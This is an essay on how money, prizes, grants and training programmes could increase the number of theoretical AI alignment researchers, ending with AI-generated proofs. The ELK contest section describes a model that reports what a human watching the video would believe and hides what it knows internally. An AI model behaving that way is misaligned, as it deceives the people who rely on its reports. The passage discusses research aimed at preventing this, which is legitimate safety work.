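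Nobody has measured how much the supply of alignment theorists responds to pay. The economist Austan Goolsbee studied scientists and engineers in general in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). Most research spending goes on salaries, and training a scientist takes years, so he expected a sudden increase in government funding to raise pay before it produced more research. American wage data supported this, as pay rose when the government spent more on research, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who do a lot of defence work. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves could be 30 to 50% too high. He also pointed out that companies without government money have to pay the higher wages too.

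Goolsbee's result fits the people who are already in the field. If Resolution pays twice what other theory groups pay and hires from them, those groups must raise salaries or shrink, and the number of theorists stays the same for some time. The result fits outsiders less well, because Goolsbee studied a whole country's scientists, whose number can't grow quickly. Alignment theory is tiny compared with mathematics, so a few dozen mathematicians changing subject would transform it, and they wouldn't need to be trained from scratch.

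### The offer to Terence Tao

People who propose very large salaries usually have someone like Terence Tao in mind. Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2006 and is known for the range of his work. Forum users have suggested paying him, or people like him, to work on alignment since at least 2014. *Have You Tried Hiring People?* suggests paying him $500,000 to spend six months a year on alignment, with the other six free for whatever he liked. Kokotajlo replied that people had proposed this several times before.

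Colbourn (2023) worked out the idea in most detail in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*. A panel of leading alignment researchers would name the people they most wanted, and each would receive something like $5 million for a year's work. The fellowship would begin with a two-week retreat, one week for reading and one for talking to alignment researchers, and only those who became interested would get the longer offer. They could take the fellowship as a sabbatical, and their universities could be paid as well, for example $5 million to UCLA alongside $10 million to Tao.

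Colbourn's design avoids raising everyone's pay, because the fellows would not be on any group's payroll. At $5 million, a fellow would still cost nearly three times as much as the extra theorist in the example above, so the plan makes sense only if the fellows are much better than ordinary recruits.

It's not clear that anyone ever made such an offer. Yudkowsky had written that MIRI would "absolutely pay" Tao if he turned up wanting to work on the problem. But he said every advisor he had asked thought money couldn't get someone of that calibre to work on problems that didn't interest them, and that MIRI had "extensively verified" that this didn't particularly work with university professors either. He didn't say which professors MIRI had approached or what it had offered them. Kokotajlo thought, but wasn't sure, that MIRI had once paid strong academics to engage with its work.

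In June 2022 an anonymous forum user, P., asked whether anyone had contacted Tao, and published a draft email to send him if nobody objected within about two weeks. P. then learned that somebody with a much better chance would be contacting Tao soon, and turned to other people. A reader later asked what had happened, but no one in the discussion reported a result. Meanwhile, Colbourn privately asked people and organisations whether they would run his fellowship. Some were interested, but none would take it on. He was about to publish the plan when FTX collapsed. By the time he published it, in March 2023, he thought a worldwide halt to developing artificial general intelligence was more urgent.

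The advisors' prediction about Tao may therefore be right, but the people who repeat it have not reported testing it. Testing it badly could also do harm. One reader told P. that the draft email was pushy because Tao had no reason to trust a stranger's opinion of what was urgent. Another warned that each clumsy approach would make Tao less willing to listen to the next one.

Other people doubted that Tao was the right target. A commenter on *Terry Tao is hosting an AI to Assist Mathematical Reasoning* complained of hearing the proposal several times a year with no explanation except that he is famous for being very smart. One of P.'s readers expected more from approaching younger people who had done impressive technical work and were far less busy. This seems right to me on cost alone, because the money for a $5 million fellowship would pay 25 mathematicians $200,000 each. A funder would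 also learn much more about how mathematicians respond from 25 offers than from one.

There is better evidence that money can move mathematicians when the new work suits them. A reader of P.'s post gave the example of Abhinav Kumar, who left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies after helping to solve a famous problem about packing spheres. The Chinese company Huawei has recruited four Fields medallists, but Colbourn notes that all four kept working on subjects very close to their earlier research. Mathematicians still at universities are largely those whom money has failed to move, and Colbourn concedes that the people he wants have presumably already turned down hedge funds.

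### What it took to recruit Scott Aaronson

The recruitment of Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, is the closest thing to a successful test of whether pay can draw in established mathematicians. He had known about the alignment problem for years when, in 2022, commenters on his blog asked what it would take for him to work on it. He said provisionally that he would take a year's leave for $500,000. He had also written that he would need a technical problem he couldn't resist. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, made him a serious offer, and Aaronson joined the company that summer. His leave lasted two years.

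At OpenAI, Aaronson designed a way to watermark a language model's text. The method uses a pseudorandom function, a standard cryptographic tool, to influence the model's choice of words, so that someone with the key can recognise the text later but an ordinary reader notices nothing. The work is useful and he was well prepared for it, but it isn't a step towards a complete solution to alignment. The offer changed the subject of his research much less than advocates of complete-solution agendas would have wanted.

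Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) suggests that this is typical. Myers studied the U.S. National Institutes of Health, which funds projects that scientists propose themselves and also invites applications on particular topics. He compared the text of these invitations with scientists' earlier papers to measure how close each topic was to a scientist's own work, then looked at who applied and how much money was on offer. Scientists mostly applied when the topic was close to their own work, and it took a lot of extra money to persuade them to move even slightly away from it.

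Myers measured research budgets, not personal salaries, and biomedical scientists have laboratories and trained staff that are expensive to redirect. A mathematician can change subject with little more than new reading. But moving from number theory to alignment is a much bigger change than any Myers studied, and it means giving up years of accumulated expertise. A funder might therefore do better to look for alignment problems close to a mathematician's own subject than to double the fee.

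High fees can also attract the wrong people. Colbourn worried that his fellowship would appeal to brilliant people who saw it as easy money with no results expected, and that some might acquire a taste for wealth and go on to make AI more capable. He thought this might be reason enough to abandon the fellowship, and suggested asking candidates for a research plan before paying them. He was less troubled that some fellows would write clever papers irrelevant to the danger. But those papers would take up the time of the few people able to see what was wrong with them, who would find an irrelevant paper by a Fields medallist harder to ignore than one by a student.

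### Paying after the work is done

A prize lets a funder judge only the finished work, whereas an employer has to judge people before they have done it. In his list of arguments on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky had a little more hope for promises of "big money retrospectively" than for paying recognised geniuses in advance. With such promises, one funder could reward results while others decided whom to support in the meantime.

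With a prize, the funder pays nothing for failures, and people whom no hiring committee would have considered can enter, but the researcher bears the risk. A commenter in *Have You Tried Hiring People?* wanted prizes of about $10 million for any research that Yudkowsky or Christiano judged to be progress. Suppose a mathematician thinks that two years of work would give her a 5% chance of winning one. Her expected reward is $250,000 a year, which is more than most professors earn, but she has a 95% chance of getting nothing. A tenured professor can take that gamble alongside her job, but a postdoc would need financial support while he works.

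Large prizes should therefore suit established mathematicians better than beginners, provided the mathematicians care about the money. Some don't, such as Grigori Perelman, who turned down the $1 million that the Clay Mathematics Institute awarded him for proving the Poincaré conjecture. Entrants must also believe that the funder will still have the money in five years, which has been harder to believe since FTX collapsed.

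One of P.'s readers described a scheme in which a funder would pay 100 leading mathematicians and machine learning researchers $1 million each to work on alignment for a year, and would promise $100 million to whoever solved it. Even if all 100 failed that year, some might keep trying for the prize or persuade their colleagues to try. The salaries alone would cost $100 million, a little less than the guaranteed part of Resolution's grant, and would pay for only one year of each person's work.

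The prizes people have offered for alignment work are much smaller. An early one began in November 2017, and its organisers, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, reported the first results in *AI alignment prize winners and next round*.

The three organisers had planned to give away $5,000 but, pleased with more than 40 entries, gave $15,000 to six winners. According to LessWrong, the forum that hosts a record of the prize, entries fell from 40 in the first round to 37, 12 and 10 in the next three, and the organisers blamed a lack of prestige and the time it took them to run the prize. Sums like these could encourage people who already cared about alignment, but were unlikely to interest a mathematician who didn't.

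### The ELK prize

ARC ran a larger contest in early 2022 on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report the information it has internally. ARC's standard example is a model that predicts what a security camera guarding a diamond will show. If a thief replaced the diamond with a convincing picture, the model could have information that the diamond was gone even though the video looked normal. ARC wanted a training method that would make the model answer questions about the diamond using that information, rather than give the answers that a person watching the video would believe.

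The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any proposal that survived ARC's published list of counterexamples, which are situations in which the known methods would fail. To defeat such a proposal, ARC would have to think of a new counterexample. ARC would also pay up to $50,000 for a promising idea that was new to it. Entrants didn't have to solve the problem. ARC even paid for ideas it had already considered, because a major purpose of the prizes was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

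This design made judging much easier. Judges can tell reasonably clearly whether a proposal survives a fixed list, but whether it "moves alignment forward" depends on their whole view of the field. The design also let ARC pay for partial progress on a theoretical problem, which a single large prize for a complete solution cannot do.

According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and gave a total of $70,000 to eight of them. The largest award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks, then a doctoral student in mathematics. ARC credits him with the idea of requiring a model's answers to change only a little when the world changes only a little. For example, a thief trying to steal a diamond might put a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until one attempt happens entirely between two frames.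 An honest model would give nearly the same answers for the last two attempts, but a model that only repeats what a viewer would believe would switch to answering that the diamond was safe.

ARC's counterexample was that a model's internal description of the world might not change smoothly. If the model stored its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" would barely alter the description but greatly change its meaning. Marks's rule could then penalise the honest answers. A mathematician with little background in machine learning can follow exchanges of this kind in an afternoon.

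The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, and several contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen. But most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered, and it admitted that it had underestimated how similar the proposals would be.

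This similarity can support either side. Dozens of people, many working in their spare time, reached ideas that had occurred to ARC's own researchers, so the ability to get that far is evidently not very rare. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropic funder and not a mathematician, estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest. His proposals would have earned $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. Yet if the next hundred entrants mostly repeat the first hundred, adding people at this level produces little new. The contest could not show how far the best entrants would have got with a year's salary.

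Contests also take up judges' time. If each of the 197 proposals took an hour to read and answer, they took about five weeks of one person's work, when ARC had only just begun to hire. ARC acknowledged that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, that it had surely made mistakes, and that it didn't have time to correct them.

The ELK prize was a fairly cost-effective way to recruit. Jacob Hilton won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 for another, and he later became a permanent member of ARC's theory team. If he joined because of the contest, ARC gained a permanent researcher for $274,000 plus the judges' time, far less than the $1.8 million in the pay example. But Hilton was already working at OpenAI and might have joined anyway. Several other winners were also in the field, including Abram Demski, then at MIRI. The contest found people interested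 in alignment and gave them a reason to engage with ARC's version of it. The published results don't mention any mathematics professor whom it drew away from another subject.

### Grants for people who keep their jobs

A mathematician gives up less by working on a university grant than by taking a salaried job in a theory group, because she keeps her post, students and pension and spends part of her time on the new problem. The UK AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project on this basis in July 2025, with £15 million from the government and partners including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The programme has since grown to about £30 million and offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million. It announced awards to its first 60 projects in February 2026.

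The institute organised its call for proposals by academic subject. Besides experimental work, it covered computational complexity, game theory, learning theory, cryptography and probability, and described alignment problems that specialists in each could work on with methods they already had. Myers's findings support this approach, since a funder can offer researchers less money when the new work is closer to what they already do.

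*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, shows how close such a problem can be to an existing subject. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, who can follow only short arguments. The paper compares this to interactive proofs, which complexity theorists have studied since the 1980s and in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. If both systems play perfectly, a judge who could check only fairly simple claims alone can get correct answers to a far larger class of questions. A complexity theorist can, without first becoming an alignment researcher, start to study whether real systems would behave this way and whether honest arguments would win when the honest side can't carry out a long computation.

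ARC's search for estimation methods could work the same way. Winer would like to hand this search to academics, and it would also suit a prize because it has a clear test of success.

University grants also provide mentors for newcomers, since much of the money pays for doctoral students and postdocs whom the professor supervises. A theory group has to find mentors for its new hires among its own staff. A professor may know little about alignment at first, but can give the ordinary supervision that Open Philanthropy's advisors found missing at MIRI.

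Academics may win grants by describing what they were going to do anyway as alignment research. Suppose a funder gives 40 professors £500,000 each, £20 million in all. Each change of subject costs about £670,000 if 30 of them take up a problem they would otherwise have ignored, but £2.5 million if only eight do. The list of funded projects would look the same either way, and the professors might sincerely believe that their usual work was relevant.

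The Alignment Project's first grants are less than a year old, and a theoretical paper can take longer than that to write, so it's too early to say which case it resembles. The institute could find out by comparing the people who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. If the winners are still publishing on alignment two years after the money runs out, and the others never started, the grants will have added theorists to the field. The comparison would also give the first real estimate of how much it costs to add a theorist.

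## Can training programmes produce new theorists?

The Alignment Project's grants go to people who already have posts and know how to do research. Training programmes take students and recent graduates who are willing to change direction but can't yet do the work alone. Most programmes last one to three months. The organisers choose the participants, teach them the subject or give them a reading list, find each a mentor with a suitable problem, and hope that someone will hire or fund them afterwards.

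Choosing people takes a lot of work. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 2,203 people applied to the fellowship's summer 2026 round. Language models rejected the applications that clearly fell short and graded the rest, and 804 people then applied to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and 126 got offers.

The teaching can be quite conventional. Iliad, an organisation that promotes applied mathematics in alignment, runs a four-week course called the Iliad Intensive. Students attend for about six and a half hours a day, five days a week, and cover a new topic each day. On the day about reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), they could choose between theoretical problems and a programming exercise.

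A good problem for a newcomer is small enough to finish but still teaches the larger research programme. One example MATS gives for fellows at ARC is estimating the permanent of a matrix, which is very hard to calculate exactly when the matrix is large. The fellow's method has to compete with random sampling. This is a small version of what ARC wants to do with neural networks, and a mathematician can start on it without knowing much about AI.

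Employers hire mostly through recommendations. They told MATS that the best evidence about a candidate is the opinion of someone they trust who has worked with the candidate, which a fellowship can supply. But they said three months is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. That is a serious problem for theory groups, whose members work independently most of the time.

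### MIRI's study groups and summer fellows

MIRI began by holding workshops, usually about a week long, where mathematicians worked on its open problems. In 2014 it started MIRIx, a programme that covered the expenses of people who organised their own local meetings on MIRI's research. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski both belonged to the Los Angeles group as doctoral students, and both later joined MIRI. If the group led them to join, MIRI recruited two of the best-known people in agent foundations for very little money. But they were already interested enough to attend, and nobody seems to have counted how many other members went on to do theory.

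The Summer Fellows Program was more selective. MIRI ran it with the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning techniques. It had 50 applications for 20 places in 2017 and over 170 for 30 places the next year, according to MIRI (2018). MIRI thought the 2018 group was extremely strong and went further into alignment problems than earlier groups. Six interns also spent ten weeks at MIRI that summer, mostly studying how an agent can trust the successors it builds.

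Including the cost of all nine of that year's interns, MIRI spent roughly $57,000 for each one it wanted to hire. This is cheap, though the figure leaves out the time MIRI's researchers spent with the interns. It also doesn't cover the 30 summer fellows. MIRI's reports describe the fellows' enthusiasm and collaborations, but don't include how many were still doing theory a few years later.

Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 for people with strong technical skills to spend three to six months retraining for alignment work. MIRI took no formal applications, and a member of its staff chose the recipients. By that summer MIRI had made two grants. It had enough money left for several more people, but could fund only those its staff came across.

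### Programmes for theorists in 2026

MATS is the largest of the fellowships that take theorists, but most of its fellows do experimental work. Of the 126 people who got offers for summer 2026, 36 ticked theory as one of their interests. Applicants could tick several tracks, and 107 of the 126 ticked empirical research, so at least 17 of the 36 ticked both. The number who did theory that summer may be well below 36.

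The same figures are weak evidence that theory mentors were turning good people away. Mentors ranked 75 applicants who were interested in theory, and fewer than half got an offer, compared with nearly three-quarters of the ranked applicants interested in empirical work. Theory mentors may have had more suitable candidates than they could supervise, or they may just have made longer lists in case some people declined.

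MATS (2026) is offering fellows in its next round $6,400 a month for twelve weeks, almost $18,000 in total, plus housing, meals and travel. Fellows on technical projects can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing. Theorists who work mainly with pen and paper would need little of that, so they ought to be among the cheapest fellows to train.

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, recruits people with research experience, typically a doctorate, in fields that study intelligent behaviour in nature and society. It had 18 fellows and 11 mentors in 2023, and 12 fellows in 2024. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto, used his 2024 fellowship to extend results in singular learning theory, which Timaeus also works on. Another fellow that year, Magdalena Wache, formalised a theory of how causes at different levels of description fit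 together. Perhaps a third of the 2024 fellows did this kind of theory. The others mostly ran experiments on language models, and one was a journalist learning about the field.

Six of the eight PIBBSS mentors who rated their fellows' results gave them at least 7 out of 10. Most of the mentors also thought their mentoring had been more useful than their usual work. They had volunteered, so they probably already liked mentoring, but their answers are a reason to doubt that every hour spent with a newcomer is lost to research.

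The Iliad Intensive is the course most clearly designed for theorists. In April 2026 it accepted 16 of 40 applicants, mainly on mathematical ability, and gave each $5,000 towards travel and housing. When a reader asked whether two calculus courses, some probability, and private study of linear algebra and real analysis would be enough, the organisers answered that it probably would have been for the April group. That is far less preparation than ARC asks for, and the 40% acceptance rate is unusually high. The course was new and few mathematicians had heard of it, so the small number of applicants is weak evidence of how many would want to take it.

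Demand has grown since then. Iliad scheduled further courses for June and for every month from August to November. It also runs a mentored fellowship with Principles of Intelligence, which Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists as paying $6,000 a month for three months. In the summer Iliad (2026) added three groups of fellows, all starting before the end of the year, because of the number and quality of its applicants. All of its alumni finished within the past few months, so it's too early to know how many will still be doing theory in two years.

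### Learning without a mentor

AFFINE, which had earlier sought grants for former MIRI researchers, held a month-long seminar for 30 people in 2026. Its organisers wanted newcomers to think about what the alignment problem is, without having to produce a paper by the end. They thought there were too few good mentors, and that following one would discourage people from developing their own ideas. So participants taught each other, using an app to list topics they could explain and to book sessions. Nineteen mentors, some there for only part of the month, also gave talks and advice.

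At first, participants didn't believe that nobody would judge their output, and they tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers had to tell them not to attempt anything they could finish in a month.

On average, participants rated their likelihood of recommending the seminar at 9.1 out of 10 and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. However, some had never intended to be researchers and wanted to work on policy or public communication. AFFINE collected the ratings only about a month after the seminar and gave no figures for how many participants started doing theory.

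Such ratings can be of little use to a funder, as an earlier programme shows. The London company Conjecture started Refine in 2022 to produce theorists with research agendas quite unlike existing ones. All five participants said they would highly recommend it, and together they wrote about 25 posts. Adam Shimi, who ran it, nevertheless gave it zero out of five in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but not radically different ones. Another was still working on an agenda, one had found an opportunity to help the field grow, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly.

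Shimi blamed his own choices more than the participants. He had advertised on websites and forums where people already discussed alignment, so the applicants resembled one another and the existing researchers. He could have chosen people better suited to the uncertainty of independent research and taught them the state of the field from the start. He decided not to run the programme again.

Five people are too few to show that this can't be done, and Shimi's standard was very high. Many established theorists would fail it, because they work on agendas that someone else started. Two of the five were doing original research soon afterwards, which by a gentler standard would be a good result for a programme of a few months.

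### How many alumni stay

The usual estimate is that about 80% of alumni go on to work in AI safety, but this covers the whole field, not theoretical alignment alone. MATS reports 80% for its alumni from before 2025, and Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found a similar figure across 647 profiles from nine programmes. Clay worked quickly, partly with AI tools, and used his own judgement of what counted as AI safety. His sample included only people who had mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who left the field are less likely to do. MATS's alumni survey has a similar problem because it is voluntary. MATS warns its analysts that successful alumni are more likely to respond, so they should treat the results as an upper limit.

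Clay's sample included 31 people from PIBBSS, but he did not separate theorists from the rest. A PIBBSS fellow who now tests language models for an AI company would count as a success in his figures, even if that fellow had left theory. None of the programmes described here has published how many of its alumni still do theory.

A researcher could count the past fellows who became theorists with fairly little work. The names of many past fellows are public, and spending half an hour on each of 500 would take 250 hours, or about six weeks. Learning how many would have become theorists without the training would be harder, because programmes would also have to follow the people they narrowly rejected. MATS already keeps records of the applicants whom its mentors ranked but who got no offer.

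### What the 2026 surveys found

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships this year. Many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to the author's unpublished data, and many still leave places empty. Acceptance rates are higher at some programmes, such as MATS, which made offers to 5.7% of its applicants, and Iliad, which accepted 40% in April.

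*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* concluded that the field has enough promising juniors but too few seniors to guide them. MATS had reached the same view in late 2025, after 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. Because organisations couldn't spare the time to train anyone, they hired only people who needed little supervision. Candidates who might have become good researchers with a year's help therefore had nowhere to get it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* acknowledges relying heavily on MATS, so the two findings aren't really independent.

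The numbers are also hard to reconcile. If 80% of 2,000 fellows found work in AI safety, the field would gain 1,600 people in a year, but Marcus Abramovitch estimates that only about 1,400 people now work in it full-time. The number of fellows may be too high, partly because some people do two fellowships. If it is right, most of this year's fellows will not find jobs in the field, and the 80% figure comes from a time when there were far fewer fellows.

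Nearly all of this evidence concerns experimental work. The employers whom MATS interviewed mainly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an established agenda, and neither survey gives separate figures for theory. Theory could be even shorter of supervisors because it has so few senior people, but it also has far fewer newcomers, so each senior theorist may have fewer to supervise. Most of the technical organisations did expect researchers who create new approaches to become more valuable within two years. Some theorists do such work, but so do some experimenters.

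### Twenty seniors and their students

Suppose there are 20 senior theorists, and each trains three newcomers every two years. If one newcomer in four becomes a senior, the 60 people trained in the first two years produce 15 new seniors, bringing the total to 35. After six years there are about 107 seniors. If only one in 20 becomes a senior, the first round adds three, and after six years there are about 30.

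If each senior trains *k* people in a round and a fraction *p* of those trainees become seniors, the number of seniors is multiplied by 1 + *kp* each round. The table shows how this growth changes with *k* and *p*, and what happens if a fifth of the seniors leave every two years.

| Newcomers per senior every two years | Share who become seniors | Seniors who leave every two years | After two years | After four years | After six years |
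|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 4 | None | 35 | 61 | 107 |
| 3 | 1 in 20 | None | 23 | 26 | 30 |
| 6 | 1 in 20 | None | 26 | 34 | 44 |
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 5 | 31 | 48 | 74 |
| 3 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 | 19 | 18 | 17 |

All these figures are invented, but 20 seniors is not an absurd number for a small field whose seminar could gather 19 mentors. The weakest assumption is probably how quickly newcomers can train others. A twelve-week fellowship doesn't make anyone a senior researcher, and few people can direct others' theoretical work two years after starting their own. If newcomers needed another two years of independent work before they could train anyone, there would be 50 seniors after six years instead of 107, even if one in four succeeded. It can happen faster. Mateusz Bagiński was a PIBBSS fellow in 2024 and a mentor at AFFINE's seminar in 2026. But he is one person, and someone who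 can help at a seminar might not be ready to supervise a student for two years.

Money has a limited effect on how many newcomers each senior can train well. A group can hire a research manager to arrange projects and meetings, and that person doesn't need to be an outstanding researcher. It can also use a written course, such as the Iliad Intensive's materials, which about 15 researchers prepared and each new class can reuse. But MATS has about 100 mentors for each group of roughly 120 fellows, and PIBBSS had fewer than two fellows per mentor in 2023, so organisers evidently don't think mentors can take on many people. Doubling the number of newcomers per senior in the table raises the final number only from 30 to 44.

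The share of newcomers who become seniors matters more, and funders can raise it by paying people after their training ends. If one newcomer in four has the ability, but only one in five of those finds several years of paid work on theory, then one in 20 becomes a senior. Anyone counting only the successes would conclude that talent was very rare. Under these assumptions, funding everyone with the ability would take the field from 30 seniors to 107. At $200,000 each, the extra 77 would cost about $15 million a year, a little over half of what Resolution could spend each year if it spread its guaranteed grant over four years.

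If only one newcomer in 20 has the ability, the same money would achieve almost nothing, because the able people would already have posts. A funder can find out which case applies by paying a few years' salary to 20 people who do well in a fellowship and would otherwise leave the field. If five of the 20 become good theorists, the shortage was partly one of posts. Paying each of them $200,000 a year for three years would cost $12 million, and would produce some theory whatever the result.

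Training may be worth funding even at the lower rate. Three-month stipends of $18,000 for 20 people total $360,000 for each one who eventually becomes a senior theorist, before housing, staff and mentors' time. The trained theorist then needs a salary. But the $360,000 is paid only once, whereas raising pay to attract theorists, in the earlier example, cost about $1.8 million a year for each person added.

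### Newcomers who compete for the same posts

After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 300 of its mathematicians settled in the United States, giving economists an unusual chance to see what happens when many able people enter a field that has no extra posts for them. George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied the effects in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). Soviet mathematics had developed largely in isolation and was strong in some subjects, such as partial differential equations, and weaker in others, so they could compare Americans who suddenly faced many Soviet competitors with Americans who faced few.

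American mathematicians who worked on the same subjects as the Soviets began to publish less relative to other American mathematicians. They also became more likely to move to a lower-ranked university, and many stopped publishing fairly early in their careers. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the drop in American ones, so Borjas and Doran found no sign that American mathematics as a whole had grown much.

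Training more theorists could have the same effect if the number of posts stays fixed. A funder that supports ten independent researchers a year and receives twice as many good applications will support ten better people, but still only ten. The rejected applicants will have spent months learning a subject they can't work in. However, the number of posts in alignment theory is much less fixed than it was in American mathematics in the 1990s. Resolution alone intends to hire dozens of people, although many will not be theorists, and it doesn't yet want people who need much mentoring.

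The pace at which funding grows also matters. The budget of the US National Institutes of Health doubled between 1998 and 2003, from about $14 billion to $27 billion a year, then stopped growing and fell behind inflation. Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen describe the result in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009). Universities had expanded and taken on more young researchers, but the number of grants stopped rising, so each applicant's chance of winning one fell. Freeman and Van Reenen argue that research budgets should grow steadily and that funders should favour younger scientists, who have more years to use what they learn.

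Philanthropic spending on AI safety is growing much faster than that. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists four large funders, including Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation, that gave about $490 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.7 billion in 2026. Some of this money may be counted twice. A rise this large in one year will still draw in many people who will need posts in 2028 and 2029, and nobody knows how much the funders will give then. A donor with $30 million for young theorists would probably do better to spend $5 million a year for six years than $10 million a year for three, because those who began in the first year could then still have a salary when they were ready to teach others. The slower schedule would be worse if AI becomes superhuman within three years, because half the money would arrive too late.

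### Looking in more places

*Invisible Geniuses* (Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule, 2020) followed people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, between 1981 and 2000. Higher scorers went on to produce more mathematics, so a contest at school age can help predict later research output. But contestants from low-income countries later published 34% fewer mathematical papers than contestants from rich countries with the same score, and received 56% fewer citations. Some went into other careers, and others had worse training or fewer opportunities.

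This counts against the view that everyone with exceptional ability will find their way into research, but it is weaker evidence about alignment theory. Olympiad contestants have a few hours to solve precisely stated problems, which is closer to ARC's search for estimation methods than to agent foundations.

If talent is rare but scattered, a shortage of it is a reason to spend more on finding it, and the programmes that look for it may themselves be short of money. PIBBSS had to cut its closing retreat in 2024 for budget reasons, and it couldn't formally open applications for 2025 until it had confirmed funding. A mathematician deciding in the autumn what to do the following summer may not wait for applications to open. In 2026 Iliad is adding places because it likes its applicants, so money seems to be less of an obstacle than it was two years ago, at least for programmes that funders already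 know.

How much a funder should spend on searching depends on how rare the ability is. Suppose a four-week course at $5,000 a person is enough to recognise it. If one participant in 100 has it, finding each one costs $500,000, which is reasonable for someone who may work on the problem for decades. If it's one in 1,000, each costs $5 million, and the funder would need a cheaper test before the course.

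Around 600 pupils now compete in the Olympiad each year. Offering all of them such a course once they reached university would cost a funder $3 million, less than 2% of Resolution's grant. With 30 students in each class, this would take 20 classes. Iliad has scheduled six for 2026, and its classes have so far had fewer than 30 students, so it would have to find many more people who can teach the subject.

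## Can AI systems do the work that theorists are too few to do?

Training a senior theorist takes several years, even in a good programme, while an AI system can start on a proof as soon as somebody pays for the computing time. If AI systems can do a large part of a theorist's work, donors can fund theoretical work without hiring anyone, and the field could use far more money than its small number of people would lead one to expect.

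A theorist chooses a problem, finds definitions that make it precise, proves something about it and checks the proof. In the past year AI systems have become very good at proving, and computers can do much of the checking. There is less evidence about whether AI systems can choose problems and find definitions, and most of it is less encouraging.

### Proofs for a few hundred dollars

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer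 science. The conjecture is that certain puzzles are hard to solve even approximately.

If each family settled one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems. The true rate may be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it thought significant. But the failures cost money too. If a failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one, each family took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, counting failures, rather than three. That is still very little compared with the time mathematicians spend on a well-known open problem.

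Other mathematicians have not yet confirmed most of these results. OpenAI told reporters that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt, but it didn't publish the prompts or the computing used on each problem. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised people to treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate its results.

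Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, ran a smaller experiment whose costs are public, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, picked 68 unsolved ones that he considered important and difficult. Five AI models each had one attempt at every problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247. The other four solved none.

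Most of the cost again went to failed attempts. The whole run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five of the problems for a total of more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 each. A theorist at the top of ARC's pay range earns $44,000 in less than six weeks. Two months later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks solutions from any source, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's October release.

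So money can already buy proofs of some very hard problems if somebody has stated them precisely. Erdős and other mathematicians had stated these problems decades earlier.

### What a computer can check

Having many proofs would be little help to a small theory group if its members had to check every line. In Epoch AI's experiment nobody had to, because the models wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step and reject wrong proofs.

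Writing a proof in Lean can take much more work than finding it. An OpenAI model had earlier settled Erdős's unit distance problem, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, with an 18-page proof. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain. The library consists largely of established mathematics, so a theorist who wanted to verify a theorem about self-modifying agents would probably have to write the definitions first.

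Lean helps least with those definitions. It can verify that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. A public library already had Lean statements for 50 of Bloom's problems. AI systems wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked that they matched the originals. If an AI system proposes a new definition of when an agent can trust its successor, there is no original to compare it with, so a theorist has to decide whether the definition captures anything worth calling trust.

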